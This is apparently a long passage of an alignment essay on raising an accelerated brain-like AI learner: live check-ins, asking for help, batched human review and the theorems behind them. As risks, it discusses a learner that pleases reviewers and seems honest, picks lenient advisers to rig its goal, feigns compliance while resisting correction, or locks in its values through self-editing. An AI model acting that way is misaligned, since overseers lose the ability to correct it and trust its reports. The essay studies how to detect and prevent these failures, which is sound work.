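Once the drive is established, imagined observers could replace some live contact. Byrnes points out that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. He is unsure how long such motivation lasts without real contact. People who are isolated or have unchecked power tend to start behaving badly, which suggests that virtue needs occasional real encounters with someone who might catch you doing wrong. But researchers might find the mechanism behind this need and adjust it in an AI. Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right set-up.

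For a planner, one of the most important open questions is whether approval only has to start a process that then sustains itself, or has to keep recurring. If it only has to start the process, 50 hours may be ample. If it has to recur, the important figure is the longest time the learner goes without seeing anyone, and at high speed-ups even a short staff break is a long time for the learner.

Live approval can also be dangerous. Suppose the learner wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Byrnes notes that Hugh will sometimes approve when honesty isn't involved. Since his approval is what all these occasions have in common, the learner may become good at pleasing him. Seeming honest is also probably easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how the learner comes across. More hours with Hugh would give the learner more practice at pleasing him and seeming honest.

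Byrnes therefore puts more hope in virtues that grow out of something the learner already likes. A mind that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things could come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then take pride in being that way itself. He thinks this is roughly how his own scruples about honesty developed. He would still include real people, partly because the AI is supposed to share its insights with them, and partly because wanting their approval has good effects as well as bad ones.

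Unlike approval, correction depends on what the learner itself has done. A learner can find out from a film about a liar that people dislike lying, but not that its own answer last Tuesday was misleading. Somebody has to look at that answer, though batched review will often be enough. Live correction is better when the fault is hard to see from outside, because a person can ask why the learner did something, find out that it misunderstood a promise, and correct the misunderstanding instead of punishing the act.

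### Seeing what the learner has become

Contact also helps staff get to know the learner, just as parents learn what their children are like by living with them. Staff could learn a good deal by reading records of the learner's life, which would take none of its time, but they couldn't ask follow-up questions that way. In conversation, a person who finds an answer slightly off can ask more about it or come back to it from another direction.

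Even this conversation need not slow the learner down, because staff could talk to a snapshot, a copy saved at one moment, while the original carries on. But by the end of an hour's interview, the findings would describe the learner as it was six subjective weeks earlier. The original also wouldn't remember the interview, so it would gain nothing from it. Live hours with the original are therefore best kept for conversations that are meant to change it.

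### Whether small doses carry over

The animal and infant experiments can make 50 hours look like plenty or almost nothing, depending on whether one matches the total number of hours or the share of the young animal's life. The table shows both conversions next to the running example.

| Learner | Live contact | Share of life | Hours for the same share of 20 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppies, one week of play | 10.5 hours | 0.45% of the first 14 weeks | 782 |
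| Infants hearing Mandarin | 5 hours | 0.07% of the first 10 months | 120 |
| Monkeys playing with other infants | 20 minutes a day | 1.4% | 2,433 |
| The running example | 50 hours | 0.03% | 50 |

The learner gets nearly five times as many total hours of company as the puppies did, but only about a sixteenth as much as a share of its life. To match the puppies, a developer would need a run of about 40 days instead of nine and a half. Matching the monkeys would take about 15 weeks.

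If contact triggers a response that the genes have already prepared, total hours are the better guide, and very few can be enough. The puppy results fit this well. Ten hours of play is far too little to teach an animal from scratch how to live with people, and the puppies did about as well on the final handling test whether their week of play came at three weeks of age or at nine. If contact instead has to compete with everything else that happens to the learner, its share of life matters more, because the lessons of a few conversations could fade during the subjective months that follow. The monkeys played every day, so their results can't show whether total hours or share of life is the better guide.

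Timing may matter more than either, but it is hard to say what an animal's age would correspond to in an AI. A puppy's fear of strangers develops as its brain matures, largely regardless of how much it has seen. Other sensitive periods depend partly on experience. For example, a kitten's visual system stays open to change for longer if the kitten grows up in the dark. A brain-like AI has no body that matures by itself. Its sensitive periods, if it had any, would depend on how quickly its models of people developed and on how its programmers let its capacity for change decline. The programmers might be able to keep a period open until the staff were ready.

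All of these animals also had evolved drives that prepared them to respond to company, and all of them lived at the same speed as their companions. No experiment has varied speed, since no animal can live a thousand times faster than its keeper. The figures in the table are therefore a poor basis for choosing a number of hours of contact. They do make it plausible that a learner with well-copied social drives could manage with much less contact than a human child gets, but they provide no evidence that any amount would be enough for a learner without such drives.

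A developer could run the same experiment on small learners long before raising a full-scale one. The developer could give copies the same hours of contact at different ages, or different numbers of hours at the same age, and compare how they then treat people. Freedman and colleagues had 34 puppies, but a developer could use thousands of initially identical copies. With that many copies, staff time would again be the limit, so the trials would have to be short.

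### Whether childhood lasts

This effort would be wasted if the effects of childhood wore off, and Byrnes thinks that to a large extent they might. Parents often shape how their children behave at home, but then the children move to a distant city and find over the years that other habits and beliefs suit them better. Through continual learning, a brain-like AGI should likewise settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting suit its innate drives and the world it lives in. As a starting point, Byrnes advises designers who want an AGI to stay safe for a long time in the real world to mostly forget about its childhood.

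Byrnes then gives several reasons why this is too simple. People from very different cultures and religions do end up with different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect can damage children permanently. Even if everyone would eventually drift towards the culture that suited them best, nobody has unlimited time. An AGI might have less time than most people, because he expects it to take irreversible actions soon after it can. It could also edit its own code far more easily than a person can alter a brain, and so make the desires it grew up with permanent. An AI's childhood could also be much stranger than any human one, so evidence from ordinary families may understate how much upbringing matters.

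The last three of these reasons apply especially strongly to an accelerated learner. The values it holds at the end of its nine and a half days are the ones it will act on first, and it may have the chance to lock them in. Childhood would then matter a great deal even if its effects would have faded over another fifty years. But if childhood matters for that reason, the later subjective years matter at least as much as the early ones, and a team that spent all its live hours on the learner's infancy would be following the puppy experiment too closely.

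## Live check-ins at set times and on request

In the running example, the learner gets 50 hours of live contact. The staff have to decide how fast it runs while they talk to it, how to space the talks over its life, and whether it can ask for one.

### Slowing the learner or letting it run

At k = 1,000, the learner would hear one word every six minutes from someone speaking at 160 words a minute, and a half-hour conversation would take up three weeks of its life. Staff must therefore slow the learner and its simulated world to human pace for any contact that depends on a voice or a face. The learner need not notice, since its visitor would seem to talk at a normal speed and its surroundings would slow down with it.

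If the learner ran at full speed during every conversation, the example's 225 hours would fall by 50, but the conversations would take up 5.7 of the learner's 20 subjective years. With 5,000 live hours, this approach would be impossible because the conversations would take 570 subjective years.

Written questions are different because the learner can do other work while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled AI agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent can search for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send a question. The researchers proved that an agent with other work may do best to ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works, even when the same agent with nothing else to do should search first. In one of their examples, adding a unit of other work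 raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%, but asking early was still the best policy.

Waiting is riskier when the question is about something the learner is about to do. If a staff member needs two minutes to read and answer, 33 subjective hours go by for the learner, and it may act on a guess. The staff can pause the learner, which delays training by two minutes. They can also save a snapshot, let the learner carry on, and go back to the snapshot if it guessed wrong. Going back undoes only what happened inside the simulation, so anything that could affect the real world calls for a pause.

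### Spacing the hours

The table spreads the 50 hours in five ways. The last column shows how long each gap lasts for the staff.

| Schedule | Sessions | Longest subjective gap | Same gap on the wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 half-hours | 73 days | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Half the hours in the first two years | 50 half-hours, then 50 more over 18 years | 131 days | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| All in the first five years | 100 half-hours | 15 years | 5.5 days |
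| Ten milestones | 5 hours at each | 2 years, if they come evenly | 17.5 hours |
| Mixed | 60 half-hours evenly, 20 hours in reserve | 122 days at most | 2 hours 55 minutes |

For a given number of sessions, even spacing keeps the longest gap as short as possible, which suits a learner whose wish for approval fades without company. Holding more sessions early makes sense if the learner has a sensitive period, but holding them all in the first five years leaves it without human company for the next 15, including the time just before it begins to act in the real world.

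Tying the sessions to milestones brings people in when there is something to talk about, such as the first time the learner deceives another character or the day it finds out that it is an AI. But nobody knows in advance when the milestones will happen. If five of the ten sessions take place in the first four years, the rest will be more than three years apart on average.

Shorter, more frequent sessions would reduce the gaps. Three hundred ten-minute sessions would come every 24 subjective days, but each visitor would first have to catch up on those 24 days, and another subjective week would pass during ten minutes of reading unless the staff paused the run. Night cover matters at least as much. Eight hours with nobody on duty would add a gap of 333 subjective days to any of these schedules. Pausing the run for eight hours a night would avoid that, but would lengthen it from nine and a half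 days to two weeks of real time.

The mixed schedule looks like the best starting point because it limits the longest gap between check-ins and still leaves time for unexpected requests. How much time to reserve for those requests depends mainly on how good the learner is at asking for help.

### Who calls the meeting

In principle, people could watch the learner and step in when something looks wrong, as users of current AI agents do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupt it in 5% of turns. Experienced users let it do so in over 40% of sessions and interrupt it in around 9% of turns. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble.

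Nobody can keep watch over a learner that runs a thousand times faster than a person. Someone who takes three seconds to notice a problem and press a button is 50 minutes late in the learner's time, and someone watching at normal speed sees only a thousandth of what happens. The learner, or a program that monitors it, will therefore have to start most unscheduled meetings.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

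*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models ask for information they need. Three to five necessary facts were hidden, made vague or contradicted in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Models could ask for these facts through a tool that answered only questions about real gaps. Four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

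The benchmark scores a model's questions on precision (the share that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the model asks about). It takes the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't do well by asking about everything. A model that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. The GPT models mostly failed on recall, because they filled the gaps with confident assumptions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. Developers can therefore teach a model to ask better questions, at least about facts.

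The same study gives a good reason not to rely on scheduled meetings alone. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. Many questions come up only once the work has started, and a learner whose next visitor is due in 122 days will have settled most of them for itself before the visit.

If the hardware favours hundreds of learners living at about human speed, as Cannell expects, the learners will also compete for the same staff's time. Wang and colleagues show that no fixed way of scoring questions individually always gives the best order. In their example, question A is urgent but the agent will probably find the answer itself, question B is less urgent and harder to look up, and only a person can answer question C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should take A first. If C is also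 waiting, the person should start with B, because the agent will probably answer A itself in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. By their measure, it did 18% to 31% better on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

### Asking when progress stalls

One simple rule is to ask for help when learning stops working. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built such a rule, called SPARQ, for a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube. The arm asks for help when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. An oracle standing in for a person then chooses its next action. The arm can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait out a cooldown after each one.

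They suggest setting the number of steps without improvement to one or two times the length of a typical attempt, and adjusting the cooldown until the budget lasts. In the running example, the 20 reserve hours would allow 120 ten-minute calls, or one every 61 subjective days. A 61-day cooldown would make the calls last through the whole upbringing, but a learner with an urgent question could have to wait two months.

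Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. It always succeeded with each of three ways of asking for help. Asking at every opportunity used 26.6% of the budget, SPARQ used 13.2%, and asking at random moments used 12.6%. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute the success of random asking to the easy task, on which help is about equally useful at any time. They still prefer SPARQ because it asks questions at a steadier rate, which is less tiring for a person.

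SPARQ would be harder to use for values because it needs a measure of progress, and honesty has none comparable to the robot arm's distance from the cube. A learner that gets steadily better at telling people what they want to hear is improving by most measures a program could compute, so it would never trigger the rule. SPARQ also subtracts a small amount from the arm's reward for every question, which makes sense for a robot arm but could teach a young learner that asking is unpleasant.

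### Asking when uncertain

A learner could instead ask for help when it is unsure what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an agent that had learned the wrong goal. The agent had to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and kept running. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, was the mentor it could ask.

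Help always improved the agent's results, but the agent asked for it at the wrong times. With rules based on how unsure it was of its next move, it rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, where it found nothing after passing the coin. Over 1,000 levels, asking at random worked significantly better than these rules and about as well as a more elaborate method that looked for unusual patterns in the agent's internal picture of the game.

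To find out why, the researchers trained two separate programs, directly on the test levels, to decide when the mentor should take over. The program that was given the screen handed control to the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was there and never when it wasn't. The program that was given only the agent's internal representation did so more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and tended to do so near ledges. Apparently the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. Running right had always earned the reward, so the agent had never needed to detect the coin.

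This is worrying if we hope that a learner will ask for guidance about its values. An agent with the wrong goal may be quite certain what to do, and become uncertain only when something blocks that goal. Random timing worked as well as the clever rules in both experiments. Until a learner's requests are shown to be better than chance, the staff should therefore keep most of the hours on the schedule and hold some of those sessions at random times.

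### What the theorems guarantee

Experiments on a robot arm and a video game are weak evidence about the worst that could happen. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out mathematically when an agent can become independent of its mentor without ever making a disastrous mistake.

In their model, an agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Some mistakes are catastrophes, which can't be repaired. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, just as someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely never learns how likely a crash was. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs, so a 99.9% chance at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000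 steps.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the number of steps T grows, a good algorithm should bring both the expected regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks a question toward zero.

Since the agent can't learn from payoffs, it has to apply what the mentor did in one situation to others like it. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works better the more alike the situations are, which they call local generalisation. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, then

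loss of payoff ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. A doctor who knows how a colleague treated one patient can treat a very similar patient the same way at little extra risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. They prove in their first theorem that worst-case expected regret approaches 1 for every algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

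The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into f equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. The wrong action adds no risk at a section's edges and at most L/2f in the middle, which is the most that local generalisation permits. The proof lets f grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. The agent therefore never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries a risk of roughly 1/f, but the number of wrong guesses grows in proportion to T, so the accumulated risk grows without limit, like T/f, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

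That argument works only if the mentor's choices follow no learnable pattern. The positive result assumes that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a family can fit.

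The algorithm combines two methods. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of candidates that would have acted differently. Between queries it follows a candidate drawn according to the weights, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting, it also finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and queries the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one. By local generalisation, this limits the harm any single mistake can do.

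If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so both goals are met in the long run. The same algorithm does equally well if the aim is to limit total damage instead of avoiding a single disaster.

This result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, and it compares agent and mentor on the same series of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to worlds in which actions change what comes next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to heaven for ever and the other to hell, and it can't tell them apart without help. Under many earlier definitions of success, an agent that ended up in hell would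 not be penalised, because nothing it did there could make any difference. The paper instead compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently.

They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that regret shrinks to zero, the average shortfall per step does too. Both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which the paper describes as "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

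That is far too many questions for the running example, in which fifty hours of live contact provide only 3,000 minutes. Suppose the learner makes one decision per subjective minute, or 10.5 million in 20 years. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 185,000 questions if one number is enough to describe a situation, and about 5 million if it takes ten.

These are upper limits, and the paper suggests that an agent that starts with recorded data might need to ask far fewer questions. That is another reason to let a learner watch a lot of video before it starts calling people. But the algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to do, and the researchers say it is not ready for practical use.

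Sometimes no mentor will be free. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor and can decline to act when a situation looks too unfamiliar. A simulated learner can do this easily because a program can pause the whole run until a mentor arrives. If each of 120 calls meant a three-minute wait, the pauses would add six hours.

### Whether a learner would ask

The agent in these theorems asks because its programmers coded it to. It has no feelings about the mentor and nothing to gain by staying quiet. A brain-like learner with a button for calling the staff will press it only if it wants to, and its upbringing is still shaping what it wants.

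In Byrnes's account, a learner wants to please people because of a drive called Approval Reward, which could easily distort its requests for check-ins. A child with the same drive shows its mother a drawing but doesn't mention the vase it broke. The learner might likewise spend its 20 hours of requested check-ins on things it expects people to praise, and the staff would hear least about the conduct in greatest need of correction.

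The AI might also choose whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whatever career goal a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. The process is "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world, as it would if both parents were bound to give the same answer and the child didn't know what that answer would be.

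The seven people on the staff won't always agree, and a learner that gets to know them will soon find out who is lenient about what. Assigning staff to calls at random would stop it from picking a favourite, but Armstrong and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes manipulate even a process that it can't rig. In their example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals. Each goal is still equally likely, but now the agent only has to lose, which is much easier. Similarly, a learner whose adviser is assigned at random can still choose when to ask its question and how to word it.

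A fast learner may try to work out what people would want without asking them, and could stop at a wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with no other work should search longer when interruptions are worse for the person. In one example, it asks at once if an interruption counts as up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, but only after six failed searches if it counts as 60 times as bad. A learner at k = 1,000 can think a problem over for a whole subjective day in 86 seconds, so by this reasoning it should nearly always try to work out the answer itself. But the model assumes that a successful search gives the right answer and that the agent knows it has succeeded. A learner working out what people would want can't be sure that its answer is right.

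The safest remedy is to give a separate program some of the decision about when to call a person. It could pause the run and call someone whenever a situation looked new, whether or not the learner wanted company. This would restore the theorems' assumption that asking for help doesn't depend on the learner's motives. The program would still have to detect the right kind of novelty, which CoinRun suggests is hard. A detector that worked directly from the screen image did only slightly better there than the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because the coin took up so few pixels.

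Even a perfect detector would safeguard only the learner's actions. An agent that follows the algorithm ends up acting nearly as its mentor would, but it may not care about the same things. The theorems also require a mentor with one fixed policy, which seven people on rotating shifts don't have. The theorems are therefore most useful for keeping the learner out of irreversible trouble while other parts of the upbringing shape its motives.

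### Signs that asking has gone wrong

The theorems predict that an agent learning from its mentor will make fewer requests over time, so a fall in requests is not in itself a bad sign. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The warning sign is a fall in the learner's requests without a rise in its agreement with staff. Staff can measure agreement by checking whether they would have advised the same decisions the learner made without asking. If its requests halve over five subjective years while agreement stays at 80%, the learner has stopped asking about things it still gets wrong. Staff can also put it in situations where they know it lacks something important, then count how often it asks. Without planted gaps like those in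 HiL-Bench, they would see only how many questions the learner asked, not how many it should have asked.

Staff can also learn from the content and timing of the requests. Requests that come mostly after the learner has acted suggest that, like the CoinRun agent, it notices problems only when its own plans fail. If the staff say yes 19 times out of 20, each answer carries less than a third of a bit of information on average, and the learner may be calling to get praise. If it calls more often when a particular person is on duty, it may be choosing whose advice it gets.

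The hardest failure to detect is a learner that asks for advice and listens politely but doesn't change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can modify itself could become less sensitive to correction while still appearing to comply. Staff can test for this by making two copies of a snapshot taken just before a conversation. Only one copy has the conversation, and both are then put in situations where the advice should matter. If the copies consistently behave the same way, staff should search earlier snapshots for the last one in which advice still made a difference.

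## Reviewing the learner's life in batches

Most of what the learner does will happen between check-ins, so in the running example batched review takes 400 of the 500 staff hours and produces 24,000 labels.

### The review cycle

The computers that run the learner record what it does and save regular snapshots. When enough material has built up, a program selects a batch of episodes and reviewers label them. Comparisons are often the easiest labels to give, and snapshots make them simple to set up because staff can run the same moment twice and ask reviewers which version of the learner behaved better.

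The judgements then have to reach the learner. A visitor can bring up episodes at the next check-in, but has time for only a few. For the rest, staff could replay the episode to the learner and give or withhold reward at the relevant moment. In Byrnes's theory, a Thought Assessor learns from signals that arrive while a thought is active, so a reward given weeks later without the replay would probably reinforce whatever the learner was thinking about by then. Staff can also train a reward model on the labels. Finally, they decide whether the learner carries on or goes back to a snapshot from before the trouble began.

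With 64 labels in each batch, the example has 375 batches, or one every 19 or 20 subjective days. An episode waits an average of about ten subjective days for its batch to fill.

### Pausing, running on and rewinding

At k = 1,000, the results of a ten-minute review arrive about seven subjective days late. Suppose the learner gets out of trouble by lying to a playmate. In that week it could use the same trick a dozen times and build a friendship on a false story. By the time the reviewers respond to the first lie, they have to correct a habit, and the learner may have drawn further conclusions from its success.

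The length of the delay depends on how many people review at once.

| Reviewers at once | Time to review 64 episodes | Delay if the learner keeps running | Added to the whole run if it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 minutes | 22 subjective days | 200 hours |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 5.6 subjective days | 50 hours |
| 64 | 1 minute | 17 subjective hours | 6 hours |

Pausing prevents new habits from forming during the review, but with two reviewers it would nearly double the length of the run. With 64 reviewers it would add only six hours, but each would work for a minute and then wait about half an hour for the next batch. That makes sense only if they have other runs to review in between.

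If the learner keeps running during a review, the review causes no delay unless the reviewers find something serious. In that case, staff can go back to a snapshot and lose what the learner did during the review. Pausing loses that time in every batch, so letting the learner run is faster on average. With two reviewers, if one batch in ten needed a rewind, the learner would have to repeat about 20 hours in all, compared with 200 hours of pauses. Whether or not the learner pauses, staff would also have to rerun the part of the batch that follows the mistake.

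Rewinding also erases any live conversation since the snapshot. If reviewers find a fault five subjective years after it began, rewinding means repeating about 44 hours of computing and 12.5 of the 50 live hours. Staff should therefore try to finish reviewing a batch before the next check-in starts.

Rewinding a learner also erases its experience of having done wrong. A child who lies and loses a friend may learn more from that than a child who never lied. If a team rewinds whenever reviewers object, it keeps retrying until they approve, which could favour a learner whose faults don't show up in the record. For ordinary misconduct, a late correction is probably better. Rewinding makes more sense when a lot of later learning already depends on the mistake.

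### How few batches could be enough

Mathematicians study this kind of delay in bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player has T plays on several machines and doesn't know their average payouts. Playing a poor machine costs money, but the player can find the best one only by trying them. Regret is the total payout the player misses by not choosing the best machine every time.

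In the batched version, the player commits to a series of plays and sees the results only at the end. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) starts from clinical trials, in which doctors treat a group of patients, measure the outcomes and then plan the next group. In the paper's method, half the patients in a batch get one treatment and half get another. If a statistical test shows that one treatment is better, everyone gets it from then on. If the tests haven't settled the question before the last batch, the doctors give that batch the treatment with the better average so far.

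Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options, K, by dropping the clearly worse ones after each batch. With M batches, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows as

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

With feedback after every play, the best possible regret grows as √(KT). As M increases, the exponent in the formula quickly falls towards the same ½. The number of batches needed therefore grows only as log log T. Gao and colleagues also proved that no method can make that number grow more slowly.

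So few batches are enough because long batches are safe once the player knows a good deal about the machines. After t plays, the player can detect differences in average payout of about 1/√t, so any machine still in use pays at most about that much less than the best one. If the next batch brings the total to t′ plays, the player loses at most about t′/√t during that batch, compared with always playing the best machine. Setting t′ = a√t, with the same number a each time, makes this maximum loss about the same for every batch.

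At ten decisions a second, the learner makes about 6.3 billion decisions in 20 subjective years. The double logarithm of that number is 3.1 with natural logarithms and 5.0 with base 2, so the theory suggests about 3 to 5 batches, up to a constant factor. At one decision a minute, the range would be nearly the same, 2.8 to 4.5. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Exponent of T | Regret compared with constant feedback |
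|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 79,000 times as much |
| 2 | 0.667 | 43 times |
| 3 | 0.571 | 5 times |
| 4 | 0.533 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 0.516 | 1.4 times |

With five batches, staff following this schedule would review the learner at three hours, six weeks, two and a quarter years, and nine years and eight months of age. They would give it no more feedback for the remaining ten years. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing the review times based on earlier results would bring essentially no improvement.

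Even within bandit theory, two results are reasons to treat five batches as a minimum. When one option is clearly best, a player with constant feedback can keep regret well below √T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a batched player can match this with a number of batches proportional to log T, which is about 23 here. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) covers a player who doesn't know how close the options usually are. With fewer than about log log T batches, this ignorance multiplies regret by a power of T, while with more it adds almost nothing to regret.

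### Why values need more

These theorems limit how often feedback arrives, but not how much. The player learns the result of every play at the end of each batch, but in the running example, reviewers would label only one decision in about 260,000.

The theorems also assume that each machine's average payout stays fixed. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that if payouts can change arbitrarily, regret is at least of order T/B, where B is the number of batches. Matching constant feedback then takes at least √(T/K) batches, up to a constant factor. With two options, that is about 56,000 batches, more than twice the number of labels in the example. The right response to a situation does change as the learner gets older and other people rely on it more, although no opponent is changing the payouts to harm the learner.

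New kinds of situation also raise the number of policy changes needed. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) gives a lower bound for the case in which an opponent chooses the situations and d numbers describe each option. The player then has to change policy at least about d log T / log(d log T) times, which is roughly 290 when d is 100, again ignoring constants.

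In a bandit problem, a choice has no effect on what the player faces next. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study tasks of H steps in which each action affects the next situation. Their method explores one step per batch, because a learner can't investigate the situations at step ten before it knows how to reach them. It therefore needs H batches, and they cite an earlier proof that roughly H is the minimum. Their learner can restart the task any number of times, but a brain-like AI can repeat its childhood only if staff rewind it.

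The most serious problem is that a mistake can change what the learner wants. Bandit theory doesn't account for this, because it adds up losses and assumes that the player stays willing to learn from them. That is true of a gambler, who still wants money after a week on the wrong machine and will switch as soon as the results come in. But a learner that has got its way by deceiving people for a year may no longer care that reviewers disapprove of deception. The figure of 3 to 5 batches might suit a simple skill practised under stable conditions. Nobody knows the right number for values, but it is probably much higher, and 375 seems a more sensible starting point.

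### What frequent updates achieved in a language model

The best experimental evidence for small batches comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on choices between two answers to the same prompt. The team had 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64.

The offline method collected all the choices between answers from the original model, trained a reward model on them, and then used the reward model to train the language model. The periodic method retrained both models from scratch after every 400 batches, using all the choices so far, and the new language model wrote the next answers. The online method adjusted both models after every batch of 64.

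Information-directed exploration also updated after every batch, but used a more selective method to pick the answers the rater compared. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, each predicting which answer the rater would prefer. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the system gave the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most.

This last method did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline method did with 200,000. The online method, which picked its pairs at random, also did much better than the offline one. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extrapolated far beyond the data to predict that a million choices would match a billion collected offline.

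With frequent updates, the learner risked improving for a while and then collapsing, as earlier online methods had. The team prevented this by adding a small positive amount, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

The rater was a reward model, not a person. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, and trained on human feedback. The same model also scored the final results, so the experiment measured how well each method learned to get high scores from it. If the reward model overrated confident-sounding answers, for instance, a method that exploited this would have scored well.

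The result still matters for the running example, whose 24,000 labels are close to the number at which the gain was tenfold but too few for one cycle of the periodic method, which took 25,600 choices. The online methods had the advantage of using labels on answers the model was giving at the time, while the offline method used all its labels on the original model's answers. Reviewers of a fast learner always judge an earlier version of it, and small batches keep that version recent. However, Gemma waited for each batch of choices, and its prompts were unrelated, so the experiment can't show how much late feedback harms a learner that goes on living in the meantime.

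### Choosing what to review

A random sample of episodes shows how the learner usually behaves, but it misses rare events. If the learner did something terrible in 100 separate minutes, a sample of 24,000 labels, each covering one minute, would have an 80% chance of missing all of them.

Staff could instead choose cases where the reward model is uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a wide range of uncertainty is not enough reason to ask for a comparison. If the model estimates that one action is somewhere between slightly and vastly better than another, the ranking is already clear. Their rule looks for pairs where the range for the difference between the two actions includes zero, and picks the pair whose range would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

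They illustrate the advantage with d unrelated comparisons, all easy except one in which the options differ by a small amount ε. A standard rule that uses only the width of the range needs about d/ε² labels, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But their rule gives every comparison equal importance. In an upbringing, reviewers could spend hours on whether a joke was slightly rude, so staff would need to give more weight to higher-stakes episodes.

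Experimental results differ on how much careful selection helps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat fixed ways of collecting data with as little as a sixth of the labels. Their two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, nearly the opposite of Zhao and Jun's close calls. But the aims differ, since a close call helps establish which answer is better, while a clear contrast may be more useful for teaching a model how to answer.

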